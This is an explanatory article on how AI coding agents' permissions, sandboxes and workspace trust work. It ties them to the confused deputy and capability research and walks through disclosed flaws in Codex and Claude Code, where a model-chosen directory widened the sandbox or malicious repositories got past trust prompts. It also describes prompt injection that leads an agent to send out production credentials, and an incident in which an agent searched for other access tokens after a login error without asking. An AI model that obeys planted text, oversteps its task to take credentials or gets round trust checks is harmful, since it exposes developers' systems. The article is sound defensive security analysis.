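# How permissions fail when AI agents change directories, repositories and environments

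## What are an agent's permissions attached to?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Both can run on a developer's own computer, and each session starts in a particular folder. The agent can usually edit files inside that folder more freely than files elsewhere, and it loads the project's settings and instructions.

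Such limits matter more as people supervise less. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels, according to what the tool does without permission and what a person still approves. At the lowest level, the tool suggests the rest of a line. At the fourth, it runs commands itself, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At the fifth, the person looks only at the finished result, and a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. The levels describe how people use a tool, and one product can work at several of them.

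### The life of a tool call

Suppose a developer keeps two projects in their home folder. `shop` holds the code of an online store, and `infra` holds the scripts that set up the company's servers and databases. The home folder also contains two sets of credentials (passwords and access keys), one for a test copy of the store's systems and one for the production systems that customers use. Test and production are two environments. An environment is the set of machines, data and credentials that an action affects. The developer starts an agent from a terminal in `shop` and asks it to fix a rounding error in the prices.

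The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file in `shop` by itself. It outputs a request for a tool, and the tool carries out the action, according to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code's permissions. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and checks them against rules. In Anthropic's glossary of November 2026, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

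*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through OpenAI's harness. Codex first assembles a prompt containing the developer's request, the conversation so far, a list of tools, a description of which folders Codex can write to, and a short message giving the current working directory. The working directory is the folder from which a program resolves relative file names. For example, `src/prices.py` refers to a file in the store's code when a program runs in `shop`, but to a different file, or none, when it runs in `infra`.

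The model then replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In the January 2026 version that Bolin describes, the shell tool's arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. Only the command is required, but the model can use the working directory argument to choose the folder in which the command runs. If the session's working directory changes later, Codex adds a message with the new location to the conversation and leaves the old message in place.

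The harness checks the call before it takes effect. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are scripts the user has installed to check calls and which can stop them. It then applies permission rules. Each rule allows a call, denies it or makes Claude Code ask the user, usually by matching a command or a path. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

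If no permission rule covers an action, the session's permission mode determines how it is handled. In Manual mode, the developer answers a prompt. In auto mode, a second model, acting as a classifier, reviews most actions. According to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. Permission rules still run before the classifier, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let any code run.

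Location affects this review too. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a middle tier in which edits inside the project directory skip the classifier because the developer can review them through version control. File operations outside the project go to the classifier, as do shell commands. The classifier therefore checks an edit to a file in `infra` but not the same edit to `shop/src/prices.py`.

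An approved call reaches the disk in one of two ways. If the model calls the edit tool, the harness opens `prices.py` and changes it. If the model calls a shell command, such as the one that runs the store's tests, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test program, and the test program may start others. A program started by another program is called a subprocess. The harness has checked the text of the shell command, but it has no list of the files the tests will read or write. In both cases, the harness adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the developer without calling another tool.

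### Folders, sessions and trust

The working directory is easy to confuse with the project root, which is the top folder of the project, to which a harness ties file access, settings or trust. Some products call it the workspace root. When the developer starts the agent in `shop`, the two coincide. Had the developer started it in `shop/src`, they would differ, and in Claude Code the difference has effects. By default, as Anthropic described the product in October 2026, the agent has access to files in the folder where the user launched it, but a saved approval for a shell command goes into a settings file at the root of the git repository and applies anywhere in that repository. (Git is the version-control system that most developers use, and a repository is a project under its control.)

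A path that begins with `shop` can lead outside that folder if it passes through a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to another file or folder. For example, a link inside `shop` can point to `infra`. The canonical path is the full path after the system has resolved relative parts and symbolic links.

A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own history and temporary approvals. Claude Code ties each session to the current directory, but Anthropic explains that if the developer switches to another branch of the repository, the agent sees the new branch's files while the conversation stays the same. A session can also contain subagents, which are agents that the first agent delegates part of its task to. In a subagent, the delegating agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would. Anthropic points out that a task can look fully authorised there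 even if no person asked for it, so auto mode also checks the task when it is delegated.

Workspace trust is a user's recorded decision that a folder's own settings may take effect. It is needed because a repository can include its own allow rules, written by whoever wrote the repository. According to Anthropic's October 2026 account, Claude Code does not apply the allow rules in a project's shared settings until the user accepts a dialog. It applies the project's deny and ask rules either way, since those can only restrict. It records the acceptance for the repository's root. According to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may start in read-only mode until the user explicitly trusts the working directory.

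### Five places to attach a limit

Codex and Claude Code each rely on more than one mechanism. Codex has a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system sets on the files and network a process and its children can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (June 2026) explains that tools such as git and test runners inherit this limit when the agent starts them. Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code's is off until someone turns it on. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not the built-in file tools, according to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation (October 2026).

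Other rules match the text of a command. Claude Code compares a shell rule with the command the model wrote, and Codex compares a rule with the command's opening words. According to OpenAI's reference for Codex rules, "allow" lets a command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. Rules about paths can belong to either layer. Claude Code has read and edit rules for its file tools, while OpenAI's *Permissions*, in a July 2026 copy, describes a beta feature that marks each path as readable, writable or denied and enforces these limits on the commands Codex runs.

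| The limit attaches to | Mechanism | What it means for the agent in `shop` | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path | Read and edit rules | A rule can allow edits under `shop/src` and leave `infra` uncovered | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| A path | Workspace trust | Accepting `shop` lets the repository's own allow rules take effect | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| A command's text | Shell rules | The test command runs without a prompt, whatever files the tests touch | Anthropic, October 2026 |
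| A process | Sandbox | The test program and everything it starts can write in `shop` and in a temporary folder | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| A session | Approval of file edits | One "yes" to editing can last until the session ends | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| A user account | The operating system's own login and file permissions | Commands outside a sandbox can open `infra` and both sets of credentials, because the developer can | Anthropic, November 2026 |

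The account is the widest of these limits, and the only one left when nobody has configured anything narrower. Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the same terminal. Security researchers call this ambient authority because a program can use it just by naming a resource.

Two limits on the same folder can cover different tools. Listing the credentials as unreadable in Claude Code's sandbox settings restricts shell commands, but Anthropic warns that it does not stop the built-in file-reading tool, which follows the permission rules instead. Limits can also differ for reading and writing. According to an older copy of Anthropic's documentation, from May 2026, sandboxed commands can by default write in the working directory and its subfolders, and can read the whole computer except certain denied directories. With those defaults, a sandboxed test run could read `infra` but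 not alter it. It could also read both sets of credentials, unless they were in a denied directory.

A deny rule that matches the text of a shell command covers the form in which the model usually writes that command. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule does not match the same program started another way, so it is not a security boundary around that program. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is written.

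Approvals vary in what they are attached to and how long they last. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* (May 2026 version) describes two prompts that look much alike to the person answering them. If a developer chooses not to be asked again about a file edit, that approval is attached to the session and ends with it. The same choice about a shell command is attached to the project's repository and permanently covers that command there.

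No row in the table attaches to an environment. The test and production credentials are two files in one home folder, and a path rule identifies them only by their paths. A shell rule that permits a database command matches the command's text, whichever database the command reaches. Network rules help to some extent. Codex keeps network access off by default for the commands it runs locally, and both products accept lists of permitted domains, but a domain list can separate test from production only if the two have different addresses. The gap is serious because a developer may be unable to undo an action in the wrong environment. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the developer can restore `prices.py`, but Anthropic says no such copy is possible for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

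Instructions also don't change an agent's permissions. The developer can write "leave `infra` alone" in the project instructions file that the agent reads at the start of a session, but this only affects what the model attempts, not what the harness allows. In Anthropic's words, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model."

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes a rule applies to the wrong place. For example, a developer allows edits in `shop`, but the harness resolves a relative file name from another folder and the edit lands in `infra`. In other cases the rule works as written, but the agent is mistaken about where it is and loads production credentials, thinking they are for the test system. Neither failure involves an attack or a disobedient agent. The second fits one of the four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might take a dangerous action, the honest mistake,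 in which the agent takes a shared resource for a test one or someone else's branch for its own.

In other cases, prompt injection misleads the agent. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Anthropic's glossary lists files, web pages and tool results as places where it can appear. Even if every permission applies exactly where the developer meant it to, the planted text can do harm, and the permissions determine how much. An agent confined to `shop` with no network access can damage the store's code, while one that can also read the home folder and reach the internet can give away the production credentials. For this reason, Anthropic says a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access.

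An agent may also knowingly exceed its instructions. For example, it may understand which folder the line about leaving `infra` alone refers to and edit that folder anyway. A misaligned model, which Anthropic's list describes as pursuing a goal of its own, belongs in this category. Overeager behaviour, the remaining item on the list, is harder to place. The agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The agent knowingly exceeded its instructions if an instruction or a refusal had already ruled that out, but if it thought the tokens were meant for its task, the case is closer to an honest mistake about scope.

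In August 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, made a simpler distinction between agents that do damage by accident and agents that follow smuggled instructions. He worries more about the latter. His category of accidents includes both deleting the wrong files and clearing a production database. It is too broad for judging a fix, because a better path rule might prevent the file deletion without protecting the database.

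An enforced limit in the right place stops an action whatever the reason for it, and Anthropic makes the same point about blocking actions with a classifier. The reason matters when a limit is missing or misplaced. Training may make a model less likely to disobey or to follow planted instructions, but it cannot fix a harness that resolves a path against the wrong folder. The following sections mainly cover rules applied to the wrong place and agents misled by what they read. Both failures can happen even when the model is trying to do exactly what its user asked.

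## What are the confused deputy and ambient authority?

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for the wrong purpose because another party chose the target. This concept and ambient authority both come from research on computers that many people shared. Both apply to the agent in `shop` because it has all of the developer's rights when it runs outside a sandbox.

### Hardy's compiler

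The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system folder called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler what Hardy calls a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own folder.

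SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing records. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered and rejected several fixes to the compiler's code. The compiler could refuse to write in other folders, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in that folder. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. The output code was correct when the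 programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence, even though nobody had changed that code.

The compiler needed to write in SYSX, the access rule allowed it, and the operating system applied the rule correctly. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that the compiler had only the access it should have had, but used it for the wrong purpose.

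Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Users lent it their own rights by running it, and the staff gave it the licence. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file.

Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone entitled to pass, so nobody has to choose a key. Their real-world example is Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. A Unix program asks to open a file by name, without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails.

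To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler chose the user's authority, a request to write to BILL failed. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system also had authorities over things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down. Each new permission created security problems in previously safe programs, and each new restriction broke working programs.

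### Joining the name to the right

Hardy concluded that the system should use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. The staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler would then use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for that file and could not give one to the compiler, so the compiler would not need to examine file names.

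The idea of a capability predates the incident. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's survey of capability systems, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system supervisor. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation can do with it, such as read it but not change it. A process uses a capability by giving its position in the list.

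A computation can also start another one and grant it some of its own capabilities, with fewer rights if necessary. It cannot grant rights that it does not have. Dennis and Van Horn wanted this partly for debugging, so that a programmer could run a faulty program without exposing permanent files to it. Security researchers now use the term *attenuation* for passing on narrower authority. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that passing on a capability is easy but attenuating it is not. For example, giving a subagent every tool is simpler than working out which tools its task requires.

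### Are access lists and capabilities equivalent?

Most operating systems rely on access control lists instead. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define one as a list of the principals authorised to access an object. A principal is whatever the system grants rights to, such as a user account.

Textbooks often present access lists and capabilities as two views of one table, the access matrix, which has a row for each subject and a column for each resource. For Hardy's story, the table looks like this:

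| | The user's output file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | write | none | none |
| The compiler, under its licence | none | write | write |

An access list corresponds to a column and a list of capabilities to a row. Both contain the same information, but Miller and colleagues argue that the two kinds of system are not equivalent, and they call the belief that they are the Equivalence Myth.

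Miller and colleagues object that the table shows rights at a single moment and leaves out how they change and how a program refers to a resource. An access list is stored with a file and lists the users who may access it, so a program has to get the file's name from somewhere else, such as text that a user typed. The name and the right to use the file therefore reach the system separately, and in Hardy's case they came from different people. A capability held by a program both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so whoever supplies the name must also supply the right. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

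Access-list and capability systems also differ in who counts as a subject. Programs start and stop constantly, so listing each running program would be difficult. Access-list systems so usually grant rights to user accounts, while capability systems can give each running program its own rights. Ordinary file permissions therefore treat a coding agent and the developer's text editor as the same subject.

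Miller remarked in a 2019 mailing-list message, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, that most formal models of access control cannot express the confused deputy. The table above has this weakness because, although every entry is correct, none records who chose the file name.

The 2003 paper drew criticism in a 2015 discussion on a cryptography mailing list. In a message that Bill Frantz quoted, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit" by answering objections to capabilities with extensions to the model. Peter Gutmann objected that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice.

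Withdrawing access is a good test of these objections. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, described two problems with capability-like links in CTSS, an earlier time-sharing system. An owner could not withdraw access without changing the borrower's folder, and finding everyone with access to a file meant searching every folder in the system. Miller and colleagues address the first problem with a method they trace to a 1974 thesis. The owner gives the borrower a reference to an object that forwards requests to the resource, and can later stop the forwarding. This works, but the owner has to set it up before sharing the resource, and it does not provide a list of everyone with access.

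In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally answered the question of whether access control and capabilities are equivalent. They designed a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, a program can hold a reference to any memory location, and the system checks the program's rights when it writes there. Under the capability rules, a program can obtain a reference for writing to a location only if it has the right to write there.

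Both sets of rules prevent unauthorised writing, but they do not allow the same programs. Suppose a program can write to location A but not to B, and it tries to store a reference for writing to B in A. The access control rules let it finish, because it never writes to B. The capability rules stop it when it tries to obtain the reference. Rajani and colleagues prove that access control allows every program the capability rules allow, and more. The two are therefore not equivalent in the language they study, but the proof does not resolve Gutmann's objection about practice.

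### Checking every access and granting less

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection, including complete mediation and least privilege. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges needed for the job.

Complete mediation did not protect Tymshare's billing records. The operating system checked the request to open BILL and allowed it. The licence violated least privilege, because the compiler needed access to one file and received access to a whole folder. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the output file. Hardy notes that a solution without capabilities must protect STAT too.

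In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler needs to write to BILL itself to record charges, so even the narrowest licence leaves the billing records exposed. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not help the deputy use each right for its proper purpose.

When a coding agent runs a shell command, the harness checks only the command's text, and the operating system allows anything the developer's account can do. Unless a sandbox adds a narrower limit, nothing checks every access against the task the developer had in mind.

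Complete mediation must also account for changes over time. Saltzer warned that if a system saves access decisions, its designers must consider how later changes in authority will reach those saved decisions. A coding agent's saved approvals are such decisions. If a developer permanently approves the command that runs the store's tests, and someone later rewrites the tests, the approval still applies even though the command now does something else.

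The gap between checking something and using it can also be very short. A harness may look up a file name, decide the file is within bounds, and pass the name to a tool that looks it up again. If a folder or symbolic link changes between the two lookups, the tool opens a file the harness never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The usual fix is to open the file once, check the opened file, and keep using that open reference. On Unix this reference is a file descriptor, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to a capability. This closes the gap for one file, but a path rule also has to cover every name a program might use to reach that file.

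### The same name for different files

Changing the working directory can cause the same mismatch even if no files change, because a relative path such as `src/prices.py` refers to one file in `shop` and another in `infra`. The working directory is hidden state, meaning stored information that affects the result of a request without appearing in it.

An approval prompt or log that shows only the relative name looks the same in both folders. Suppose the developer approves an edit to `src/prices.py`, thinking the agent is still in `shop`, but an earlier command has moved it to `infra`. If `infra` has a file with that name, the agent may edit that file instead. The operating system allows this because the developer's account can write in both folders.

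A full path does not depend on the working directory, but the system still looks up the name each time, and the right to use it still comes from the account. A capability for the store's price file would refer to that file from any working directory.

Capabilities can depend on context too. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a process identifies a capability by its position in a list, so the same number can refer to different objects in different computations. A process that uses the wrong number can reach only objects that its computation already has a right to use, whereas a process that uses the wrong file name under ambient authority can reach anything that its account can.

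Saltzer described a related problem in CTSS, where one person could have different rights to the same file depending on which link they used. This flexibility caused mistakes more often than it helped.

### How well the analogy fits AI agents

Hardy's story fits a coding agent well when the harness has the user's full rights and the model chooses the file names. Suppose the agent in `shop` reads a file with planted instructions to send the production credentials to an outside address. The person who planted them cannot open the credentials, but the agent can, because the harness runs under the developer's account. That person is in the same position as the Tymshare user who knew the name of the billing file.

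In the post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the software security company Semgrep applies the idea to agents connected to several tool servers, which are programs that offer tools such as email or database access. The agent has the combined authority of all these servers, so text in an email can lead it to run a shell command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy. It proposes limiting the agent to the rights that everyone in the chain shares.

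That remedy helps when someone in the chain has fewer rights than the agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes this condition part of its definition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, a confused deputy occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers using its own rights.

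This definition suits a company assistant with more rights than the people it serves. Under it, the agent in `shop` is not a confused deputy even if planted text made it open the production credentials, because the developer has every right to open them. For a coding agent, the relevant comparison is between the agent's rights and those of whoever wrote the text that led to the action. If the agent mistakes production for test, there is no confused deputy because nobody else chose the target, though ambient authority still makes the mistake possible.

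The analogy is weaker for the solution. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so once it had two capabilities, each piece of code could use the right one. A language model has no such fixed division, because it picks its targets from a single body of text that can include the developer's request, other people's code and the results of earlier commands.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run data as an instruction. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the instruction and the data separately. But a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything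 in the prompt, and nothing inside it enforces that separation. David C argues that designers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it, and should concentrate on fixed limits outside the model.

Even when capabilities can't be forged, the model still has to choose which one to use. Suppose a developer asks an agent to compare the test database with the production database and then delete old records from the test copy. If the developer gives the agent a capability to read and write each database, a misleading error message could lead it to use the valid production capability and delete records there.

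*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly argues that capabilities solve the confused deputy problem for a single request, but that a program carrying out many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. The paper requires every later step to stay within the rights that came with the original request, which it calls C₀. This would stop the agent from using credentials it had acquired for another job, but it would not protect the production records, because the right to change them was already in C₀.

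Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. By their basic definition, a program is free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no influence on what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities stop Hardy's attack because the user cannot give the compiler a reference to a protected file, but they may not help if the trusted program already has the reference.

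In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a trusted program reads a true-or-false value that the attacker controls, then writes one of two numbers to a protected location. The attacker never names the location but still decides which number goes into it. Capabilities alone could prevent all such attacks only if trusted code held no references to protected locations. Rajani and colleagues say this would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

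They suggest tracking provenance instead. The system gives each value a trust label no higher than that of any source that influenced it, and stops low-trust values from reaching protected locations. If the system also tracks influence on the program's decisions, it prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, but requires more computation. They allow exceptions for intended influence, such as a compiler's user affecting the bill by submitting a longer program.

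Such labels would be hard to use with a coding agent, because anything in the conversation may influence its next action. Under a strict rule, reading one untrusted web page could stop the agent from editing any protected file. David C similarly recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing, an idea he credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. This rule is practical for an agent that sorts email from strangers, but harder to apply to a coding agent, whose user wants it to act on bug reports and error messages from other people or programs.

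Miller and colleagues advise that a program that receives several keys should note the purpose of each one when it arrives, rather than try every key until one works. The agent in Anthropic's incident log that met a login error and searched for other access tokens was close to trying every key. A harness could refuse to use a key for the wrong purpose, but only if someone had stated the key's purpose in a form the harness could check.

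## Who decides where the project boundary lies?

Before a harness can apply a rule tied to a project, it must determine where that project begins and ends. It can use the folder in which the user started the session, a directory named in a tool call, settings stored in the repository, or Git's records of which folders belong together. The user chooses the starting folder, but the model writes the tool call, and whoever wrote the repository also wrote its settings.

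Even a perfectly enforced boundary can fail to protect anything if the harness bases it on information from the model or repository that the boundary is meant to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed three flaws of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

### A writable folder chosen by the model

Codex has a working directory, which the model can choose for each command, and a writable root, the folder where its sandbox lets commands write. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex CLI, the terminal version, the program could use the model's chosen working directory as the writable root, according to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.

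Codex wrongly treated the directory in a tool call as the boundary of the user's project. If a developer had started a session in `shop` and the agent asked to run a command in `infra`, Codex could have made `infra` writable. The operating system would have enforced the sandbox correctly, but around the wrong folder. According to NVD, the flaw allowed writing files and running commands wherever the Codex process had permission to do so. The sandbox's separate block on network access still worked.

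OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0. Codex now bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, and resolves that folder to its canonical path. This works because the boundary no longer depends on the model's output. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an advisory dated 19 September, credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the problem. It classifies the flaw as improper input validation, but checking that the model's path was real and well-formed would not have been enough, because the path to `infra` is both.

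This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. An agent that has lost track of its location could name the wrong directory as easily as one that has read planted instructions. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes a stricter arrangement in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. The user selects a folder, and Cowork makes that folder and Cowork's settings folder available inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. Code that the agent runs there cannot see the user's other files, so the model cannot widen the boundary through a tool call.

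### Settings that took effect before the trust prompt

A trust dialog protects the user only if the harness waits for the user's answer before acting on a repository's settings. Claude Code did not wait in versions before 2.1.53, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. It worked out the session's permission mode from several settings files, including the repository's, before deciding whether to show the dialog. A malicious repository could select a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog too and start in that mode without the user's agreement.

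The faulty assumption was that a permission mode in a settings file reflected the user's choice. A developer may reasonably turn off prompts for their own session, but a stranger whose code they have downloaded should not be able to do it for them. OSV lists the flaw under CWE-807, the standard category for security decisions that rely on untrusted input.

Anthropic also describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, about code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change. Hooks can come from a repository's settings as well as from the user, and this repository defines one. Claude Code read project settings at startup, so the hook ran before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. In the other cases, Claude Code processed other input from the folder before the user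 had consented.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it parses or executes the project's own configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though these actions feel local.

Even working out who wrote a settings file can require care. Claude Code keeps a developer's personal settings for a project in a file inside that project, and it normally applies the file's allow rules without waiting for the user to trust the folder. If Git tracks the file, however, the rules may have come with the repository, so Claude Code waits for trust before applying them. It uses Git to check whether the file is tracked, but Anthropic explains that it runs Git only after the user has trusted the folder, and until then it usually holds the rules back. Claude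 Code probably delays the check because some of Git's own settings can make Git run other programs, which could include a stranger's code.

After changing the order, Anthropic also restricted what a repository's settings can do. According to its settings guide, since version 2.1.257 they cannot turn on the mode that bypasses prompts, even if the user trusts the repository. Codex has similar restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. It ignores all of a project's settings, hooks and rules until the user trusts the project. Even then, it ignores project settings that would redirect credentials, change how Codex authenticates to a model provider, or run notification commands on the user's machine.

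### A folder that named its own project

The third flaw involved Git worktrees. A repository usually has one folder of working files, which shows one branch, or line of development, at a time. According to Git's manual, a repository can have several such folders, so that a developer can work on more than one branch at once. Git calls each folder, together with its metadata, a worktree. The original is the main worktree and the others are linked worktrees, which share everything with the repository except files specific to each folder.

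Suppose the developer wants one agent to fix the rounding error in `shop` while another redesigns the checkout page. They can create a linked worktree called `shop-checkout` for the second agent. Both folders belong to the same repository, so a developer who has already trusted `shop` would gain little from being asked whether to trust `shop-checkout`. To apply the earlier decision to the new folder, Claude Code must identify the folder's repository, which Git records in a small file that points to the repository's shared data.

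Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used this file without validating its contents, according to NVD's May 2026 entry for CVE-2026-40068. They treated any folder that pointed to a trusted project as part of that project. But an attacker could make the file in a malicious repository point to a different project that the user had trusted. Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and immediately run the malicious repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted project, and the victim had to copy the malicious repository and start Claude Code inside it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

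This is close to Hardy's story of the compiler. The attacker supplied a name, the user's saved decision supplied the permission, and Claude Code combined them. Greater care when trusting the original project would not have helped the user, because Claude Code showed no trust prompt for the malicious one. Anthropic's repair kept the convenience of letting worktrees share trust with their main folder.

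### Git's ownership check

Git had a related problem in 2022. When someone runs Git in a folder, it looks for a repository there and then in each folder above. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes how, on a computer with several users, one user could put a repository in a shared folder above another user's working directory. Git would read that repository's settings, some of which can make it run commands with the victim's rights. Git's programmers had assumed that a repository found in this search was safe to use.

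From version 2.35.2, Git stops searching upward when it reaches a folder that belongs to a different user, unless the user has listed that folder as an exception. The check needed another fix later that year. According to Git's *setup* commit message, the first version checked who owned the top-level folder, but not who owned the repository's data or the file that can point to that data. An attacker could still cause harm by creating a repository in a folder that the victim owned but other people could write to. OSV's *CVE-2022-29187* lists the fix in version 2.37.1 and in updates to seven older series.

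Ownership may also be the wrong thing to check. Maitin-Shepard (2022), in *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*, objected on Git's mailing list that people often own folders whose contents they have no reason to trust, for example after unpacking an archive from a stranger. Another participant replied that the flaw concerned only computers with several users. Maitin-Shepard answered that the flaw was part of a wider problem, in which even commands for inspecting a repository were not safe by default.

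His objection matters more for coding agents than the original flaw does. On a developer's own computer, a newly copied repository normally belongs to the developer's account, whoever wrote the code, so an ownership check would pass in both of the Claude Code cases above. The check can establish who put a folder on the computer, but a harness must also establish whether the user accepts what is in it.

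Coding agents use similar searches to find projects. By default, Codex looks upward from the working directory for a folder that contains Git's data and treats it as the project root, though users can choose other markers for the root. This search determines which settings Codex considers, and the separate trust decision controls whether Codex loads them.

### What a trust decision covers

Workspace trust came to coding agents from code editors. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, originally dealt with each danger separately. *Workspace Trust* (Microsoft, 2021) gives the example of ESLint, a tool that checks code for errors, which needed its own dialog because it could run as soon as a project loaded. Notebooks with embedded scripts had a different warning. In 2021, Microsoft introduced a single decision about whether to trust the whole folder.

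Visual Studio Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, according to its current manual, Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. The user can browse and edit files, but the editor disables or limits features that could run the project's code. Microsoft has since restricted AI agents too, because an agent might read any file in the project, and any file could contain a prompt injection.

Terminal agents have adopted versions of the same idea. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the feature in Gemini CLI, where it is off by default, and Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes it in Vibe Code. The table compares the products as their makers documented them in 2026.

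| Product | What stays off until the user trusts the folder | What one decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The project's allow rules, extra folders and most environment variables | The whole repository, except other repositories nested inside it |
| Codex | The project's settings, hooks and rules | The project, with a separate decision for each hook |
| Visual Studio Code | Agents, terminals, tasks and debugging, and some settings and extensions | The folder and all its subfolders |
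| Gemini CLI, if the user turns the feature on | Project settings, environment files, tool servers, custom commands and automatic tool approval | The folder, or its parent and everything below it |
| Vibe Code | The project's configuration, skills and agent files | The folder, or the full repository |

For Visual Studio Code, Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another, so that the user doesn't have to answer for each project. A repository's location then determines whether it is trusted, so a developer who copies a stranger's repository into the trusted folder trusts it without being asked. If the developer in the running example trusted their whole home folder, the decision would cover `shop`, `infra` and every repository they added there later.

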